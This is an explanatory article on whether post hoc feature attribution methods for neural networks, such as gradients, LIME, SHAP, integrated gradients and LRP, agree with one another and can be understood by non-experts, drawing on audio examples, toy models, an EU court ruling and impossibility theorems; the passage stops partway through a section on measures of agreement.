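# Do post hoc explanations of neural networks agree with one another, and can non-experts understand them?

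## What post hoc explanations are and what it means for them to agree or be understood

A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced by a separate method after training. The model is usually a neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a recording, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with access to the network can inspect those numbers, but nobody can tell from them why a given input led to a given output. Explanation methods try to show why. Most of them produce a feature attribution, which scores each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a moment of sound) for its influence on one output. Developers use the scores to look for faults in a model, and organisations use them to account for its decisions. Both uses are difficult because different methods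 can give different scores for the same output of the same model, and many of the people who want an explanation have no training in machine learning.

A case from music shows the first problem. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) applied two explanation methods to one output of a network that estimates the probability that a clip contains singing. The 1.6-second clip had a voice over instruments for the first 0.9 seconds and only instruments after that. The first method, SoundLIME, divided a picture of the sound into 24 blocks and selected the three that most raised the singing score. The second produced a saliency map, a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap over the input, and marked single points of the picture. The three blocks contained 62.5% of those points. They cover an eighth of the picture, so they would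 have contained about 12.5% of points scattered at random. The two results therefore match far better than chance, but more than a third of the points lay outside the blocks, so a person who saw only one result would get a different idea of which sounds mattered than a person who saw only the other.

In *What are You Listening to?*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) tried a third method on a singing detector and a clip from the same song, again with about 0.9 seconds of voice followed by instruments. This method marked a single connected region covering frequencies from 300 to 1500 hertz during the first second.

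### Sound as a picture

The picture in these examples is a spectrogram. Time runs along one axis and frequency along the other, and brightness shows loudness. A held note appears as a horizontal line, usually with fainter lines above it for the overtones, and a drum hit appears as a vertical stripe. To make a spectrogram, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, measures the strength of each frequency in each slice, and places the measurements side by side. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, made spectrograms from one-second recordings of spoken digits. Their slices were 57 milliseconds long, each starting about 4 milliseconds after the last, and each spectrogram measured 227 by 227 points.

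That square has the shape of a small photograph, so engineers can reuse network designs developed for images. This is the main reason so many audio networks take spectrograms as input. Becker and colleagues used AlexNet, a well-known image network, with few changes. Networks can also work on the raw waveform, the sequence of air-pressure values. In the same study, the spectrogram network recognised 95.8% of the digits and the waveform network 92.5%, but the two also differed in design and training, so the gap is only weak evidence that spectrograms are the better input. Singing detectors often use a mel spectrogram, which spaces the frequencies roughly as human hearing does. The detector in the opening case takes one with 80 frequency bands and 115 time steps, or 9,200 numbers for 1.6 seconds of music.

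Audio research borrowed both its networks and its methods for explaining them from work on images. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) applies four image methods to spectrograms of machine noise, and according to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), most explanations of audio networks still point to parts of the input, such as regions of a spectrogram or stretches of a waveform. These explanations are harder for non-experts to understand, meaning here people with no training in machine learning or in reading spectrograms. Most people can see that a heatmap over a photograph covers the dog, but few can tell that a heatmap over a spectrogram covers the second overtone of a voice.

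One way round this is a listenable explanation, which plays the important part of the recording as sound. SoundLIME's blocks are large enough to be heard, and when Mishra and colleagues played the three blocks from the opening case, they heard singing in each. They noted in their 2018 paper that the scattered points of a saliency map have too little sound around them to be audible.

### How the methods compute their scores

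In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the main methods into one notation, which the formulas below follow with small changes. Here $x$ is the input, $x_i$ is its $i$-th feature, $f(x)$ is the output under study (such as the singing score), and $\phi_i$ is the score the method gives feature $i$.

The simplest score is the gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

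The gradient for feature $i$ measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. Many saliency maps show the gradient or a variant of it. The map in the opening case showed a variant, because Mishra and colleagues damped the negative values on the way back through the network to get a cleaner picture.

The gradient's main weakness is that it can give a score of zero to a feature that contributes most of the output. Suppose a model computes $f(x) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.1\,x_2$, so the first feature's contribution is capped at 1. When $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1.1, and the first feature contributes 1 of that. But the gradient for the first feature is 0, because a small change in $x_1$ above the cap doesn't affect the output, while the gradient for the second feature is 0.1. This is called saturation, and it also occurs in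 real networks.

Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the amount of the feature present:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

When a model is a weighted sum of its features, gradient times input gives each feature's share of the output. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. The gradients are 3 and 1, so gradient times input gives 3 and 5, which add up to the output, 8. In a nonlinear model, the shares generally don't add up to the output, and the capped feature in the first toy model still scores 0.

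SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance, the speckle that makes raw gradient pictures hard to read:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\!\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The program adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and takes the average. The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$. Very little noise gives back the raw gradient, and with a lot of noise the program computes gradients at inputs quite unlike the original. A common variant averages the size of the gradient and ignores its sign.

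Integrated gradients needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as silence or a black image:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The formula follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input. It averages the gradient along that line, usually over 20 to 300 steps, and multiplies the average by the feature's change from its baseline value. In the capped model, with a baseline of zero for both features, the gradient for $x_1$ is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is one half and the feature changes by 2, so its score is 1. The second feature scores 0.1. The scores add up to 1.1, the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. They add up to this difference for any model smooth enough to have gradients along the line. However, the scores depend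 on the baseline, and *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* warns that the choice of baseline is ambiguous for some spectrograms.

Other methods leave the inside of the network alone and experiment on it from outside. Occlusion replaces a patch $p$ of the input with a neutral value and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

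A large fall in the output means it depended on the patch. But occlusion tests only one patch at a time. If a clip contains two sung notes and either is enough for a high singing score, removing one doesn't change the score, so occlusion assigns both notes zero importance.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) switches off many combinations of patches instead. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-Agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, describe the procedure for a singing detector:

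1. Cut the spectrogram into segments. They used 20, in a grid of five along the time axis and four along the frequency axis.
2. Make altered copies with random segments switched off. They made 8,192 and filled the gaps with the average value of the spectrogram. A row of ones and zeros records each copy. With ten segments in time, an example that Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, give is (1,1,1,0,0,1,1,0,1,1), in which the fourth, fifth and eighth segments are off.
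3. Run every copy through the network and note its output.
4. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts those outputs from the ones and zeros.

The last step solves

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - b - \sum_k w_k z_k\Big)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

where $z$ is the row of ones and zeros, $x_z$ the altered copy and $b$ a constant. The fit looks for one weight $w_k$ per segment such that adding up the weights of the segments still switched on comes as close as possible to what the network really put out. Those weights are the explanation. A positive weight means that the segment pushed the output up. The factor $\pi(z)$ makes copies close to the original count for more. On the measure that Praher and colleagues used, cosine distance, the copy above with seven of ten segments on lies 0.16 from the original, and a copy with a single segment on lies 0.68 away. The term $\Omega(w)$ penalises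 complicated answers, so that the result names few segments.

Two of these steps can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. The copies are random, so a second run can give a different result. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) reports that repeated runs on one image highlighted different regions. The explanation can also depend on what fills the gaps. Mishra and colleagues found that SoundLIME's top segments changed depending on whether they used zeros, noise or average values.

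KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model but drops the penalty and fixes the weighting:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $|z|$ the number switched on. Copies get more weight the closer they are to having all features on or all features off. With four features, a copy with one or three on has weight 1/4 and a copy with two on has weight 1/8. The copies with all features on and all features off have infinite weight, so the fit must match the model's output on both exactly, and the scores add up to the difference between those two outputs.

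The odd-looking formula makes the fitted scores equal the Shapley values if the program tries every combination. Shapley values come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature switches on, taken over all orders in which the features could switch on. Suppose a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, and an absent feature counts as 0. The output stays at 0 until both are on, so the whole gain of 1 goes to whichever comes second. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2. Occlusion would give each a score of 1, since removing either brings the output down to 0. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, as the 24 blocks of the opening case allow more than 16 million, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample.

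Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, goes back inside the network:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} c_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad c_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

In this formula, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, $c_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s contribution to unit $j$, and $R$ is relevance, the quantity that the method distributes. The method works backwards from the output, splitting each unit's relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with relevance 8 received 3 from one input and 5 from another, those inputs get relevance of 3 and 5. In this basic form, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevance that reaches the input is the explanation. The division becomes unstable when the contributions to a unit nearly cancel out, so some versions add a small constant to the denominator.

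### Agreement, faithfulness and understanding

People tend to confuse three questions about post hoc explanations: whether different methods agree, whether an explanation is faithful (meaning it reflects what the model relied on), and whether the person who receives it understands it.

Judging agreement means comparing two explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with data scientists, who mostly compared the top features in each explanation, their order, and their signs (whether each feature pushed the output up or down). Almost none of them compared the raw scores, which makes sense because a LIME score is a slope in a fitted model and a SHAP score is a share of a total, so equal numbers would mean little.

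Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the model. It is harder to check because, as Sarpong and Commey stress, no answer key lists the true scores. Researchers have to test it indirectly, for example by removing the features with the highest scores to see whether the output changes, or by planting a known cause. An explanation is misleading if it leads its reader to a false belief about what the model relied on. Understanding depends on the reader as much as on the explanation, so an engineer and a singer may understand the same picture differently.

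The toy models show that the answer to one question does not settle the others. In particular, disagreement between explanations does not prove that either is wrong. For $3x_1 + x_2$ with the values 1 and 5, the gradient ranks the first feature higher and gradient times input ranks the second higher. Both rankings are correct, because a small change in the first feature moves the output three times as much, while the second feature supplies more of the total. Sarpong and Commey give a similar case with a single method, integrated gradients. For the model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, it splits the credit equally if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), all the credit goes to the second feature, because only that feature differs from its baseline value.

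Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are right, either, and it is weak evidence when the methods are similar. In the capped model, the gradient and gradient times input both give 0 to the first feature and 0.1 to the second, and SmoothGrad with a little noise gives almost exactly the same. All three methods rank the second feature first, although it supplies only 0.1 of the output of 1.1. They miss the first feature's contribution because they all look only at how the model behaves very close to the input.

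A faithful explanation can also mean nothing to its reader. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) give the example of a decision tree, which consists of a few explicit yes-or-no rules. A rule might assign a clip to "class A" if one number is below a threshold and a second number is below another. Reciting these rules is as faithful as an explanation can be. But the numbers are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compressed summary of the spectrum, and even specialists find it hard to relate a combination of them to anything audible. Becker and colleagues had the same difficulty with a neural network that recognises digits. Using LRP, they found distinct patterns for different digits, but they struggled to connect the patterns to phonemes, the units of speech that a listener would name.

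An explanation can also be easy to understand but wrong. Anyone can follow the sentence "The network responded to the voice", but it is false if the network responded to a guitar that starts when the singer does. Praher and colleagues observe that researchers themselves often judge an explanation by whether the highlighted parts look relevant to a human, which favors explanations that match expectations. A clear and convincing account of the wrong cause may do more harm than an obscure one, because the reader has no reason to doubt it.

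### Why understanding matters in law, and how to measure it

European Union law can require that an explanation of an automated decision be understandable to the person it affects. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the company had infringed the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand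 which of their data it used, and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If trade secrets are at stake, the company must submit the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. An explanation must therefore be both faithful to the real procedure and understandable to the customer.

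Researchers have several ways to measure whether people understand an explanation. The easiest is to ask participants to rate its clarity, usefulness or trustworthiness, often on a scale of one to five or one to seven. These ratings measure people's impressions of the explanation, which matter if the aim is for people to use it. But they cannot show that anyone has learned something true about the model, because a person who has misunderstood an explanation may still find it clear.

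Stated preference is a similar measure, in which participants see or hear two explanations of the same output and choose one. People find choosing easier than rating, and it avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. But it only ranks the options offered, so the preferred explanation may still be incomprehensible. With audio explanations, listeners may also simply choose the clip that sounds more pleasant.

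Forward simulation tests knowledge of the model directly. Participants study an explanation and then predict the model's output. With a singing detector, they could go through a series of clips with their explanations and say for each whether the network reported a voice. If people with explanations predict better than people without them, the explanations have conveyed something about the model's behaviour. Because the network is usually right, participants can score well by listening for a voice and ignoring the explanation, so a convincing test has to include clips that the network gets wrong. An explanation can also give the answer away, for instance if its colours show which class the evidence supports, and a correct prediction then shows only that the participant can read the colours. In a stricter version, participants predict how the output would change if some part of the input were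 different, which is close to the information that the Court suggested.

The last approach is to give people a task that the explanation should help with, such as catching the model's errors, choosing the better of two models, or deciding when to overrule one. This is the closest to real use, and it can reveal harm that the other measures miss. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, as summarised by Krishna and colleagues, found that supposedly interpretable models can leave people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. But better performance on a task may not come from understanding. The explanation might only slow people down, or persuade them to defer to a model that is more accurate than they are. To tell these causes apart, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the model's output without the explanation, and enough cases in which the model is wrong.

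## Mathematical results on why the methods give different answers

Explanation methods can differ even on models small enough to work through by hand. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 10\cdot\min(x_1, 1) + x_2$$

at the input (2, 3). This is the capped model from the previous section with larger numbers. The output is 13, of which the first feature supplies 10 and the second 3. The gradient is (0, 1), because the first feature is already above its cap, and gradient times input is (0, 3). Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (10, 3). With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature only moves from 1 to 2, where the model is flat, so integrated gradients gives (0, 3). The most important feature changes with the method and, for integrated gradients, with the baseline.

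For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 4), with a baseline of zero for both features, the output is 4. A small change in the first feature changes the output four times as much as the same change in the second, so the gradient is (4, 1). As with the product in the previous section, occlusion assigns the whole output to each feature, giving (4, 4), and Shapley values split it equally, giving (2, 2).

| Method | $10\cdot\min(x_1,1)+x_2$ at (2, 3) | $x_1x_2$ at (1, 4) |
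|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Occlusion, baseline (0, 0) | (10, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (10, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (10, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 4) |

Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on the capped model if they use the same baseline. The same is true of any model that is a sum of functions of single features, because each method then gives a feature the change in its own function between the baseline and the input. Because the effect of each feature in the product depends on the value of the other, occlusion and Shapley values differ there even with the same baseline.

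### Explanations as local linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods do the same job in different places. Each replaces the model $f$ with a linear function $g$ that imitates it around the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the neighbourhood (the distribution of these changes), and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on the changed input. The weights of the best $g$ are the explanation.

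For SmoothGrad, the neighbourhood is the input plus random noise, and the loss compares slopes. The best weights are those with the smallest average squared distance to the model's gradients at the noisy copies. These weights are the mean of the gradients, which is the SmoothGrad formula. As the noise shrinks to zero, the result becomes the plain gradient. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also compares slopes, but its neighbourhood consists of scaled-down copies of the input. If only copies close to the original input count, the result is gradient times input. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off and compare outputs, and they differ in how much each combination counts. The eighth method, C-LIME, fits outputs under random noise.

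The product shows how much the weighting matters when LIME runs without its penalty on all four on/off combinations of the two features. If all four have equal weight, each feature scores 2, as with Shapley values. If the copy with both features off has zero weight, each scores 4, as with occlusion. If that copy has a quarter of the original's weight and the copies with one feature off each have half, each feature scores 8/3.

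Han and colleagues list several methods that the framework does not cover, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer of an image network. Layer-wise relevance propagation is also not among the eight methods it covers, but Sarpong and Commey note that it reduces to gradient times input in one common case, a network of ReLU units (which pass on positive values and block negative ones) with no added constants.

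From this view, Han and colleagues derived a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the worst error that the best linear function makes over the whole input space. However well an explanation imitates the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least $d$. This follows almost directly from the definition of $d$, since no linear function has a smaller worst error than the best one. For example, the best linear function for the capped term $10\cdot\min(x_1,1)$ on values from 0 to 2 is $5x_1 + 2.5$, which is off by 2.5 at 0, 1 and 2, so $d$ is 2.5. The gradient at $x_1 = 2$ corresponds to a flat line at 10, which is exact everywhere above 1 but off by 10 at 0. In practice, nobody can call a method the best without specifying a neighbourhood.

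A test of faithfulness can also favour methods whose neighbourhood resembles the one in the test. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features and explained 100 of its predictions. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly affect the output if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when they set those features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead.

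Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that returns the model's weights when the model is linear. For continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input value. Methods that switch features on and off can also miss a dependence entirely. For example, the model $\sin(\pi x)$ outputs 0 at $x = 1$ and at $x = 0$, so occlusion gives the feature a score of 0, although the gradient at 1 is $-\pi$. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the on-off methods for binary inputs, and the gradient family for continuous inputs, along with modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input.

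This rule is less conclusive than it seems. Multiplying each weight by its input fails the rule, even though it gives each feature's share of a linear model's output, which some users want to know.

### Removing features, sharing interactions and handling correlation

Methods that all work by removing features can still give different explanations. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces these differences to how each method replaces a removed feature and how much credit it gives a feature for its interactions with others.

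*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that a method whose scores must add up to a set total needs a baseline to compare the output against. Without one, the scores would have to add up to the output itself. But a model that always outputs 5 does not depend on its features, so every score must be 0 and the scores cannot add up to 5.

Methods commonly fill the gap left by a removed feature in one of three ways. They insert a fixed baseline value, average over values of the feature found anywhere in the data (marginal masking), or average only over values that occur together with the features still present (conditional masking). For example, to remove an overtone from a recording of a voice, marginal masking would fill the gap with sound from any clip, while conditional masking would use only clips in which the rest of the sound matches.

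A feature's pure effect is the change in the model's output when that feature alone switches on. Its full effect is the change when it switches off and every other feature stays on. Shapley values lie between the two because they share each interaction among the features involved. In the product at (1, 4), each feature has a pure effect of 0, a Shapley value of 2 and a full effect of 4.

Herbinger and colleagues show both choices at work in one model:

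$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

$X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. $X_1$ varies around 0, while $X_4$ varies around the value of $X_3$, so $X_3$ and $X_4$ are correlated. For an input with $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ and $X_4 = 2$, the pure effect of $X_1$ with marginal masking is 0, because its influence cancels out over the two values of $X_2$, but its full effect is 3. The pure effect of $X_4$ is 4 with marginal masking. It is about 4.96 with conditional masking, because a high $X_4$ makes it likely that $X_3$ is 1, and conditional masking includes this in the effect of $X_4$.

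Both kinds of masking can mislead someone who wants to know what the model relied on. Conditional masking would give $X_4$ about 0.96 even if the model ignored it completely. Marginal masking avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur in real data, where the model may behave erratically. Sarpong and Commey cite a result that the two kinds of Shapley value can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated.

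Herbinger and colleagues proved that when two methods use the same masking, the difference between their scores consists entirely of interaction terms. When two methods share interactions in the same way, the difference depends only on how much the conditional and marginal distributions differ. GRANITE uses these results to divide the data into regions where the explanations are more similar. In the example, splitting the data by $X_2$ makes the pure and full effects of $X_1$ equal within each half.

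They tried this on hourly bike rentals from the US Capital Bikeshare system in 2011 and 2012. For a neural network, one split cut the disagreement between pure and full effects to 26% of its original level, a second level of splits cut it to 10%, and a third to 3%. The disagreement between marginal and conditional masking fell to 37%, 15% and 11%. For another model trained on the same data, a split between working days and other days separated rush-hour peaks from afternoon peaks, so readers could also learn something about bike use from the split.

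Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement as differences caused by masking or by how methods treat interactions, so their theorems do not explain why a plain gradient differs from a SHAP score. Effects that vary smoothly can also require many regions. The experiments used only tabular data, where features such as "working day" are meaningful to a reader. Splits on a single point in a spectrogram would be hard to interpret because such a point usually means nothing to a reader.

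Correlation causes another problem when developers retrain a model. If two features are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair of features in order. Leaving the two features tied avoids this conflict.

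Scoring features in groups can help with interactions. In the product, the output is 0 for either feature alone and 4 for both together. No pair of separate scores can match all three outputs, but a single score of 4 for the pair can. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped scores can succeed.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

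Even when methods agree, their scores may not support the conclusions people draw from them. The best-known result on this is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues; preprint 2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). It concerns methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

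The theorem treats the use of an explanation as a test. Someone sees the scores and has to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near the input, for example whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for moderately rich classes of models, any such test satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the probability of a correct answer when the first claim is true, and specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the second claim is true. Each is computed for the model that makes it lowest. Flipping a coin scores one half on both, so in the worst case the explanation is no better than guessing at random.

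Two models can give a feature the same score even though increasing that feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Suppose each model has a single feature, $x$. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B is $f(x) = \min(2x,\ 3 - 2x)$, which rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$ and then falls. Both output 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 1. A complete method's scores must add up to this difference in output, so it gives $x$ a score of 1 in both models. But increasing $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.2. Someone who uses only the score to predict the direction of the change has no way to distinguish the two models, so no such rule can be right about both.

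The proof requires a class of models that are flexible enough between the baseline and the input, as neural networks easily are. It also requires a baseline outside the region in question, because otherwise the score would depend on the model's behaviour in that region.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that misleading pairs like A and B exist, but it doesn't show how often a trained network resembles B. It also applies only to complete methods. The gradient, for example, is not complete, and it distinguishes the two because it is 1 for A and −2 for B. A complete method still gives a correct answer to someone who only wants to know how the output differs from the baseline output.

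Later papers describe the theorem in different ways. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a form of faithfulness, and conclude that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. *Sum-of-Parts* stresses that it concerns complex functions with many linear pieces. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, say it shows that attributions often fail to test properties of a model. Their description is the closest to the original. Sarpong and Commey's conclusion about disagreement does not follow from the theorem, since integrated gradients and Shapley values agree exactly for models A and B, and the reader still has to guess at the models' properties with either method.

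### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues (first posted in 2025, revised in November 2026) use a weaker standard than a correct answer to a particular question. They ask whether an explanation tells its reader anything about the model's other outputs. At first, the reader knows only the model's class and its output for one input. Many models fit that knowledge, and the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other inputs, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of outputs than before.

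If the reader knows that the model is linear, the gradient is informative, because together with one output it determines the whole model. But if the model may deviate from a straight line by even a tiny amount, the gradient is uninformative, because a very small wiggle at the input can give the model any gradient there and leave its outputs everywhere else the same. Günther and colleagues extend this negative result to all differentiable functions, and even to those whose gradient stays below a known limit. The gradient becomes informative once the reader also knows a limit on how fast it can change from one input to another.

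This fits with the gradient's success on models A and B, where the question was which way the output moves for a tiny change in the input. The gradient gives that direction. Günther and colleagues ask about inputs farther away, and without further knowledge, the slope at one point does not constrain the output there.

For SHAP, they proved a similar result about decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no splits. SHAP is uninformative if the tree can be arbitrarily deep and informative if the reader knows a limit on its depth. With marginal masking, the SHAP scores for an input depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep tree's outputs on any finite sample of other inputs can therefore change without affecting the scores. This holds even for sums of single-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution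 exactly. An explanation can be right about one input and uninformative about the next, and collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't solve this.

The analysis also applies to the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested, which tells a person what change in their data would have led to a different result. The smallest such change is informative because any smaller change would leave the decision the same. In practice, programs search for a nearby change without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. For complex models, the person then learns only the decision for one other set of data.

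These results use a strict standard, under which an explanation is uninformative if it cannot exclude any pattern of outputs with certainty, even if it makes some patterns far less likely. Günther and colleagues leave that weaker kind of evidence to future work, and their analysis covers tables, not images or sound. Trained networks are also more constrained than differentiable functions in general, but a reader could use that fact only by knowing how smooth the network is, which the explanations discussed here do not include. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still help people explore data or find bugs, but they object to using them where people need reliable conclusions, as in law or medicine.

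### Different quantities, and the user who needs one answer

Disagreement between methods may not be a concern if they compute different quantities. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed the principle that disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path from baseline to input, a way of altering inputs and a definition of an absent feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise distinguishes the quantity a method estimates from the question people use it to answer, and notes that the quantity SHAP estimates depends on baselines the analyst chooses.

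Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for checking a disagreement:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output number and use features of the same size.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if everything matches in the first three steps.

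The comparison of the two explanations of the singing detector in the previous section fails at the first step, because SoundLIME scored blocks and the saliency map scored points. A researcher could fix this by adding up the map's scores within each block, but the comparison would still fail at the second step, because SoundLIME replaces blocks with other values and the saliency map replaces nothing. The partial overlap between the two results is therefore not evidence against either method.

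However, the protocol does not check how methods treat interactions between features. In the product example, occlusion and Shapley values explain the same output with the same features and baseline, and both are exact, so they pass the first three steps. Yet occlusion gives (4, 4) and Shapley values give (2, 2), only because they divide the interaction between the features differently. The principle covers this case, since the methods switch off different combinations of features. Adding the treatment of interactions as a fifth check would make the protocol consistent with the principle.

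Disagreement between methods also reveals very little if the principle is applied strictly. Two methods that match in every respect compute the same numbers, so any difference in their results comes from sampling or a programming error. Comparing them can expose a faulty calculation, but it cannot show that a correctly calculated score is a poor guide to the model.

How much this helps depends on whether the user can say what they want to know. Suppose the capped model is a credit score, with $x_1$ as years in the current job and $x_2$ as savings in thousands of euros. An applicant at (2, 3) who wants a higher score needs the gradient, (0, 1), because another year in the job adds nothing and another thousand euros adds one point. If an auditor asks why this applicant scores higher than someone with no job history and no savings, the answer is (10, 3). If the comparison is with someone who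 has one year in the job and no savings, the answer is (0, 3). All three answers are correct, but (10, 3) is misleading for an applicant who takes it as advice, because they may spend another year in the job without raising their score.

A developer can use the protocol to avoid such mix-ups. The applicant usually can't, because using it requires knowing the baseline and rerunning the methods. Sarpong and Commey also offer a ten-item checklist for reporting these settings in studies. The checklist would help expert readers, but a non-expert would still have to understand what each setting means.

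*Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, accepts that methods measure different things and asks which result should determine whether a model is put into use. For example, explanations of the image network InceptionV3 look stable according to one heatmap method, LayerCAM, but unstable according to another, Grad-CAM++. The paper recommends choosing a network on which the methods agree, such as DenseNet201, where results varied by 1.3% between methods, compared with a drop of 17.3% for InceptionV3. This gives developers a way to decide, but LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ belong to the same family, so they could agree because both miss the same problems. The approach also doesn't help people affected by a model already in use.

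Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of defining the task and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. The credit applicant's question takes two runs. An extra year in the job again gives 13, and an extra thousand euros gives 14. To find out whether a singing detector responds to a guitar, someone can run it on the same recording with and without the guitar. This approach avoids the choice of explanation method, but it requires access to the model and a realistic altered input, and each run shows only what the model does with that input.

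## Measurements of agreement between methods on the same model

The mathematical results show that explanation methods can differ, but not how often they do so on trained networks. Researchers study this by applying several methods to the same outputs of one model and measuring how well the results match. Krishna and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) defined six measures of agreement, based on what data scientists told them they look for.

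### Six measures of agreement

Suppose a model predicts that a defendant has a high risk of reoffending, and two methods give these scores (invented for this example):

| Feature | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | +0.40 | +1.2 |
| Age | −0.30 | +2.0 |
| Length of stay in jail | +0.15 | +0.5 |
| Sex | +0.10 | +0.1 |
| Race | +0.05 | −0.8 |

The measures rank features by the absolute value of their scores. A's order is priors, age, stay, sex, race, and B's is age, priors, race, stay, sex. Four of the measures use only the top $k$ features, here with $k = 3$. The other two compare the order of all features, or of a set the user chooses.

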